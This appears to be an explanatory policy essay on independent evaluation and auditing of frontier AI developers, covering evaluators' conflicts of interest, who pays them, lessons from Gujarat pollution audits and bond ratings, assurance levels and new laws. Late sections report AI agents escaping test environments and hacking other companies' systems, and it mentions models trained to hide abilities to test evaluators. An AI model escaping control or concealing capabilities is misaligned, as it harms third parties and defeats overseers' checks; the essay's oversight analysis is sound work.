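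Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator directly, at least for a while. It is a weaker reason to choose a company that also sells the product, since Anthropic could have paid a firm that doesn't. Accenture's experience is a better argument for choosing it. Its staff see how banks and governments use AI, which most safety researchers don't, so they may notice dangers that both Anthropic's testers and METR would miss. Accenture could therefore repeat fewer of Anthropic's mistakes than METR would, even if its conflict of interest is worse.

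That would make Faculty more useful for finding problems than for declaring that there are none. Readers can more readily believe a report that a safeguard fails, because that finding goes against the interest of Faculty's parent company, than a report that it works, which the joint business might have influenced. Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude, with separate managers and bonuses, would reduce this doubt somewhat. Giving Anthropic the right to approve reports, which it had said it wanted for evaluators new to the work, would increase it.

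METR does much better on financial independence, but it isn't free of conflicts. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the concern about direct payment but not the one about personal relationships, which auditors call a familiarity threat.

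The free tokens are also valuable to METR, which uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. More importantly, METR can't do much of its work without the developers' permission. The terms of its unpaid review of Claude Opus 5.5 reflect this dependence. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. If METR published a harsh report about Anthropic, it might lose the access that makes its reports worth reading, much as Accenture might lose revenue.

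### Few people without ties

The simplest rule would exclude anyone who had ever worked for a developer, consulted for one or taken money from its investors, but this would rule out most of the people who can do the job. An embedded evaluator has to read training code, recognise when a test has failed to draw out a model's ability, and know which records ought to exist. So far, people have learned these skills mainly at developers and at a few evaluation organisations with close ties to them. When the EU's AI Office called for experienced organisations to discuss its scoring plan, it selected only 20.

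Even a time-limited ban on former developer staff would exclude many people. If AI evaluators turned the 48-month period in *PNAS*'s disclosure rule into a ban, then in December 2026 it would cover anyone who had worked at a developer since December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That would include almost everyone with inside experience of training today's kind of model.

Excluding experienced evaluators because they share some of the developer's errors could leave more dangers undetected. In the earlier example, an experienced evaluator whose errors correlate with the developer's at 0.5 leaves 12% of dangers undetected. A newcomer whose errors are unrelated to the developer's would do equally well if she missed 60% of dangers on her own, since the developer misses 20%, and 20% of 60% is 12%. But someone who has never seen a training run might easily miss more than 60% in a three-week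 visit. She would also have to ask the developer's staff to explain what she saw, and would pick up some of their blind spots.

Shares are a particular problem. An accountant who joins an audit can sell her holding in the client, but Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who come from AI companies usually can't cash out their equity until after a certain period. An organisation could keep these evaluators off assessments of their former employer and its competitors until they have sold, but there are so few leading developers that they might have little left to assess.

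Rotation is difficult for the same reason. Large companies can choose among four big accounting firms and many smaller ones. If only two organisations can properly test a developer's internal monitors, a developer that changes evaluators every few years must either switch to the other one each time or accept one that can't do the work. Rotating individuals within an organisation is more practical. It limits personal friendships with the developer's staff, although the organisation still depends on the developer for access.

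Commercial arbitration, in which disputes between companies are settled privately, has long relied on a small pool of experts. Mondaq's *Arbitrator Disclosure in 2026* explains that in specialised fields the same people inevitably meet repeatedly. A long series of appointments by the same party may give a reasonable outsider cause for doubt, even though a single earlier appointment may mean nothing, so arbitrators should disclose the whole pattern. They should also disclose relationships they consider irrelevant, because the parties are entitled to decide whether those matter. Courts have annulled awards worth hundreds of millions of euros after arbitrators withheld such information.

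AI evaluators could adopt most of this with little effort by publishing each team member's past jobs, consulting, shares and close relationships with developers. They could reserve outright bans for a current job or pending offer at the developer under assessment, unsold shares in it, and pay that depends on the result. A former employee could still explain how the developer's systems work while colleagues without that tie wrote the conclusion, much as the heart associations let conflicted experts speak but not vote. An arbitration-style disclosure would also go to the developer, which already knows who used to work for it. The public and the developer's board need the list most, and neither can object to an evaluator before the work starts unless someone publishes the names by then.

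## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator may depend on a developer for its next assignment even if none of its staff own shares in the developer, have relatives there or used to work there. In a voluntary evaluation, the developer picks the evaluator, can decline to invite it back, and decides whether to share the next unreleased model. These powers can bias the reports that reach the public even if every evaluator writes what it believes.

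Suppose that half of all evaluators are strict, half are lenient, and all are honest. Strict evaluators write an unfavourable report 50% of the time, and lenient ones 10% of the time. Each year developers renew 90% of arrangements after a favourable report and 60% after an unfavourable one. A strict evaluator then has a 75% chance of renewal each year, and a lenient one 87%. After five years, 24% of the strict evaluators and 50% of the lenient ones remain, so lenient evaluators outnumber strict ones by about two to one, even though no evaluator has changed its standards and no developer has asked for a false report.

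Evaluators may also adapt to what developers will accept. METR disclosed several such accommodations in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. It let each company withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR contested only significant redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and it stood by its conclusions. Each choice is defensible, but a report will favour a company, without anyone lying, if the evaluator drops weak claims that would embarrass the company and keeps equally weak ones that flatter it.

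The developer also controls how much time the evaluator gets. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release, although the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A rushed test tends to favour release, because an evaluator who runs out of time is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist.

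### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

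The system already had rules like those people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw certification for a false report. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

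The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
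- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

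Under the old system, the re-checks found that about 44% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while auditors reported violations in about 16%. The gap was largest for airborne particles, where the re-checks found violations in 59% of readings and auditors reported 7%. Auditors reported 73% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Many auditors were evidently making up readings low enough to show compliance, but not so low that they would attract attention.

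In the reformed group, the auditors reported violations in about 33% of readings, while the true rate was about 38%. False reports of compliance thus fell by roughly 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Too many readings still fell just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant under the old system. The same firms behaved differently when the incentives changed, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors. This is a reason to doubt that screening evaluators for personal ties will be enough.

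The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the estimated fall to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

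The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Better reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

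### How much of the result carries over

The trial tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some hints. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Audit firms working under the old system also reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their plants.

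Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could look for a lenient one. If auditors were paid more but their readings weren't re-checked, they could take the money and keep inventing readings. The 80% fall in false reporting is therefore not evidence that an AI fund would work if it copied only the central pool.

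The re-check is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant with the same method, but no instrument can measure whether an AI model would "significantly help" a novice make a biological weapon. A second trial with volunteers would be expensive, and people could dispute its interpretation as easily as the first trial's.

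Some of an AI evaluator's work is easier to re-check. Another team could rerun an automated test on the same version of the model, regrade a random sample of answers, or confirm that the records contain what the evaluator reported. These checks would catch made-up results and carelessness, which were a large part of Gujarat's problem, but not a poor choice of test or an overly generous reading of an ambiguous result. Giving evaluators bonuses when their results match the re-check might make things worse by rewarding those who stick to simple tests that are easy to repeat.

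Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An assigning body could test AI evaluators this way. For example, it could have a developer disable one monitor in a practice system, or train a test model to hide an ability, and count how many evaluators notice. This would give each evaluator an error rate without anyone needing to know how dangerous the real model is, but only for faults that somebody had thought to plant.

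Another difficulty is that random assignment needs a large enough pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and they offered to do more of the reformed audits than the researchers needed. If only two or three organisations can assess a frontier developer's internal systems, a random draw will often pick the one the developer would have chosen anyway. Frequent reassignment would also waste what evaluators learn about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. Longer assignments would suit embedded evaluators.

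### When S&P began charging the companies it rated

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers for its ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this delay to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

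Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which eliminated the difference and lowered borrowers' interest rates by about a tenth of a percentage point. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't easily explain the rise, because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

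*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation of the same change. Borrowers who pay an agency may also give it more private information, so some of the higher ratings may have been better informed. The study found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher borrower profits later.

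Both explanations may be partly right. Only certain bonds gained, which suggests a conflict of interest, but private information may also matter most for weaker borrowers. Researchers can investigate the question because they can compare the ratings with which bonds later defaulted. A finding that an AI model is below a catastrophic threshold is seldom tested against later events in this way, so a lenient evaluator could go undetected for years.

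The case for developers paying their evaluators is also weaker in AI, because evaluators have obtained private information without being paid by the developer. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to report on the Hugging Face breach, and METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026).

### Where evaluators get their money

METR can refuse such payments because it is funded by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors who fund large projects together. In August 2026, according to CNBC, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024. Commitments are not yet cash, but with that much promised and fewer than 50 full-time staff, METR can withstand losing the goodwill of any one funder.

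METR names more than a dozen sources of funding, including charitable foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its earlier position was less strict, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The current wording doesn't mention former employees or investors, who may also own shares in a developer.

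Other research groups rely more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Its *Our Funding* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had already given Epoch several grants. Epoch would find it hard to replace that money if the funder lost interest or disliked Epoch's findings.

Donors, like customers, can bias a report, though not necessarily in the developer's favour. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies for an agency paid by investors. They gave higher ratings when an important client had bet on the company's success and lower ones when the client had bet against it. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could have a similar effect on evaluators. The bias in the experiment was smaller when the rated company's own investors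 were sophisticated. Informed readers might similarly restrain AI evaluators, but only if the evaluators can publish enough for readers to check their work.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a normal, self-supporting industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but no rule that Apollo could adopt on its own would stop a developer from giving its next contract to another evaluator. Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture raises the same problem.

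Some evaluators also raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Its investors will expect it to find many more customers. If those customers include AI developers, a reputation for harsh reports could lose it business, although customers who buy AI models might pay more for an evaluator with that reputation.

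Donations can replace only part of what METR gets free from developers. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy some of the computing, but not access to a model a developer has decided not to share.

### Other people who could choose and pay

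Four alternatives would take the choice or the payment away from the developer, but each would introduce a conflict of its own.

| Arrangement | Who would choose | Who would pay | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers, by a fixed formula | The managers rely on an industry that may collectively prefer mild reports |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The body, by lot or rotation | Developers or a pool, at a fixed fee | Whoever decides which evaluators qualify can favour some of them |
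| Government evaluators | A public agency | Taxpayers | The government may want its own country's developers to succeed |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of developers' premiums | The insurer wants to keep its client and ignores losses it doesn't cover |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. Two companies at the top of that range would together contribute more in a year than METR raised in commitments in six months. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, rotate assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference.

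Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could start the fund. This would be quick, but the founding members would then have an early say in who qualifies and which methods the fund approves. Although developers compete, they share an interest in tests that none of them is likely to fail. A voluntary contributor could also leave after a bad report, so the fund would be much safer if the law required contributions.

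A neutral body could assign evaluators without running a fund. This is closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. The body would need a list of qualified evaluators before it could draw a name. There are so few candidates that including or excluding one organisation could matter more than the draw.

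Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in licensing evaluators than in assigning them to developers. In June 2025, the policy non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, includes this licensing idea. In September, California's governor signed one bill that creates a framework for such organisations and another that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who relied on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" without government oversight.

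A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing it may deter outright fraud. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed, and they still reported only about a third of the violations when the plants chose and paid them. A licensing law that let AI developers choose and pay their evaluators would have the same weakness that the experiment exposed.

Government evaluators don't need a developer's fee, and a government can pass a law to make access compulsory. But these evaluators answer to politicians. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and indicated that he would largely leave the companies alone. An agency under such a government might hesitate to announce that a leading American model was too dangerous to release. A government hostile to a particular company might be tempted to overstate the danger of its models.

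Insurers would have a direct reason to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they underestimate a danger. Koivula and Tlaie point to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into TÜV, which now certifies products from cars to medical devices. AI insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that passed a credible assessment.

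Boiler accidents were frequent enough to count and limited in scale, whereas the disasters that safety frameworks address may never have happened before and could cause losses larger than any policy would cover. An insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to investigate whether an accident could be that much larger. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI's global risks make insurance difficult and want liability laws that make developers responsible for the harm they cause. Insurers would probably be more useful for ordinary failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data, than for the dangers behind the highest capability thresholds.

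Even if someone else paid the evaluator, the developer could still refuse access to its next model unless the arrangement guaranteed it. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity, but roughly three in ten plants still filed none, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations of AI models and to specify how extensive they must be. Until then, a fund could ask developers to promise access, including a minimum testing period, before they know which evaluator they will get. A developer could still break that promise, but only publicly, and it could no longer choose an evaluator that expected less access.

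## Auditing a company against its own framework

An evaluator that no developer had chosen or paid would still have to decide which question to answer. It could ask whether a model is dangerous, whether the company followed its framework, or whether the framework is good enough, and the answers to these questions can differ.

Suppose a company's framework applies only to models it releases. Before each release, staff must test the model's skill at cyberattacks and add filters if it scores above a set level. The company tests its new model on time, adds the filters and publishes an accurate summary. But a month earlier, several hundred unfiltered copies of the model had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's servers. An auditor could still find that the company had followed every clause of its framework. The model was dangerous, and the framework was inadequate because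 it had no rules for using a model before release.

The reverse can also happen. When Anthropic finished an evaluation three days late in 2024, it broke its policy without putting anyone in danger.

Compliance is usually the easiest of the three questions to answer, because it concerns what people did rather than what a model might do. But readers may take a clean report to mean more than it does. Financial auditors have the same problem. The public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "expectations gap". The paper, which has contributors from more than two dozen organisations, proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims.

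### From a promise to a finding

The auditor first turns the framework into criteria, which are statements that evidence could show to be false. "Biology filters were running on every public version of the model from the hour of launch" is a usable criterion, but "The model had strong safeguards" is too vague to test. If a clause is too vague to convert, the auditor can either ask the company to define it before looking at any results or report that the clause can't be audited.

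The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why it matters when an auditor interprets a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading of its framework but called its own wording "ambiguous". An auditor who chose either reading afterwards would have determined the result. It would have been better to report what each reading implied and ask OpenAI to rewrite the clause.

Criteria can also change during the period under audit. Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, so an auditor of that year's decisions would have to establish which version applied on each date.

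An audit's scope is the models, months and parts of the company that it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may examine a well-behaved public model while an internal research model has much wider permissions. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the system on sale is no longer the one the auditor examined. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights on a poorly secured server.

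A manager's assurance that the filters were on is weak evidence. A record that an engineer made at the time is stronger, and a log that the auditor retrieves directly is stronger still. Interviews help show whether staff follow the written procedure or a quicker one of their own.

Auditors rarely have time to check every record, so they test a sample. Suppose staff skipped a required approval for 5% of the many changes they made to safeguards in a year. If the auditor checks 20 changes at random, the chance of finding at least one skipped approval is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 checks. These figures hold only if the auditor picks the sample, because a company that picks it could choose only changes that were approved.

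The auditor then has to decide how serious the failures are. A late signature on a change that affected nobody probably doesn't matter, but leaving a model's filters off for a weekend does. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors at this stage. If it has refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. Otherwise, a company could get a better result by withholding a bad record than by handing it over.

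In follow-up, the auditor tests whether the company has fixed the problems the audit found. METR and Redwood had not yet done this when they described their pilot at OpenAI. Audit conclusions also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. They suggest a deep review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change from day to day.

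### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Typical work and access | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
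| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions of a model and some internal information about it | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Staff may have made false statements, and the company's other models may be worse | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal safety documents, samples of logs and interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as it described, and practice matched policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
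| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very probably true, and the company has hidden no major training run | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

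The two later dates assumed heavy investment would start soon. An auditor at the lower two levels may well catch mistakes and sloppiness but is much less likely to catch deliberate deception. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms treaties, where each side assumes the other may cheat, and its designers think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

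The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that raise tens of billions, and the shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle than the price.

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

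The 2026 assessments are harder to assign to a level because length, access and breadth don't always increase together. METR's tester at Anthropic got much deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but stayed for three weeks and saw only part of the monitoring. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, and Apollo can study intermediate versions of models, but it can interview only staff OpenAI has approved. A single level would hide the weakest part of either arrangement. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit if developers bought more of them.

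A higher assurance level makes an audit's findings more certain but doesn't improve the criteria. An AAL-4 audit of the company in the first example could establish almost beyond doubt that the company had followed its framework, but the framework would still be inadequate.

### Scorecards from published documents

Public scorecards come closer to a test of whether frameworks are adequate, because they compare companies with an outside standard. The non-profit SaferAI rates how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In 2025, Anthropic received the highest score, 35%, and OpenAI received 33%.

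The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader in scope, including present-day harms and how companies share information. A panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on what they have published and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received, while Google DeepMind received a C. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, but it leaves the grading to the panel.

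These scorecards audit only documents. The graders can't check a company's logs to see whether a filter was running or whether a manager overruled the safety staff. A company could raise its score by publishing a well-written procedure that nobody follows. It would probably lose marks for deleting a promise it was already breaking, even though the deletion would make its framework more accurate. Companies also score higher for disclosing more, which is useful, but means that a low grade may reflect either poor practice or a lack of disclosure.

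They are still good at showing that a framework omits something important. Someone who only read the framework in the first example could have noticed that it had no rules on internal use, whereas a compliance auditor with full access to the company might never have mentioned the gap.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will require large developers to have outside audits every year, starting in 2028. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that the governor signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026. The law applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

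The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the internal use of models, but the developer decides what to say about each. The auditor will therefore mostly check whether the developer followed its own framework, and a developer that set a very high threshold for danger could pass every year.

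The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture as Anthropic's auditor. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with a non-profit overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of listed American companies.

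The provisions on access are stronger. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive files on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

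The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. Any further access they request is also "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law may see less than the auditor did.

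An unfavorable audit report doesn't stop a release. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and a company that has broken its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The publicity from a signed report that lists broken promises may worry a developer more than the fine.

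Making a company's own promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. If one developer commits to testing every model for four weeks and another commits to "appropriate" testing, only the first can easily break its promise. The Act partly counters this by requiring a company to publish a justification for any material change to its framework. But the company can publish the justification up to 30 days after making the change, and no one has to accept it.

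### Other duties in America and Europe

California's SB 53 already binds developers to their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have complied. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify compliance when Illinois passed its bill. According to another firm, Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties in California, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, bars private suits. Neither state required an independent audit as of July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

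The two bills that California's governor signed in September, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on the registry of auditors, deal mainly with who is qualified to do the work. A registry makes it easier to find a qualified auditor and to expose an unqualified one, but it doesn't by itself set the criteria for an audit, require a developer to hire an auditor or make anyone act on the result.

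The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the companies' own tests (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). These evaluators examine only whether a model is dangerous. The Code leaves it to the company to regularly review its framework and its own compliance with it.

Appendix 3.5 lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This is sensible for minor updates, but the company initially makes the comparison itself. The second is when the company has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Few organisations can do this work, so even a search in good faith could fail. The company must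 then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

| Text | Who writes the criteria | Who picks the auditor or evaluator | Who acts on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on subjects the Act lists | The developer | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty |
| California SB 53 | The developer, on subjects the law lists | No audit required | The attorney general |
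| New York RAISE Act | The developer, on subjects the law lists | No audit required | The attorney general |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluators and the developer, within the Code's rules on testing | The developer | The developer, with the EU's AI Office as enforcer |
| White House Accord | The signatory companies together | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

### The White House Accord

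The last row of the table covers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The White House AI accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will each assess whether the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

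This arrangement is better than the Illinois law, SB 315, in one respect, because the outside auditor reports to a board committee, whereas SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to meet the directors. It is much weaker in most other respects, with no deadline, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the arrangement doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so each could be audited against criteria that it helped to write.

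An external assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended" also lets the company decide what its controls are meant to do. If a company intends its monitors to review a tenth of its agents' work, and they do, the company would pass the assessment. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

### California's suit against OpenAI

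Courts can examine a developer's conduct without an audit law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He says the company assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks. Bonta's office calls the July breach "entirely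 foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. It also denies obstructing the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disagrees, citing an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

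The case depends only partly on what OpenAI had promised. One claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI's statements about safety misled people, so the court may have to compare those statements with the company's conduct, much as a compliance auditor would. The same claim also covers unauthorised access to other people's systems. The other claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which OpenAI could lose even if it had never published anything about safety. Accounts of the suit by the Associated Press, CBS News and International Business Times UK mention neither the Preparedness Framework nor SB 53, so the case may not test whether a framework binds its developer.

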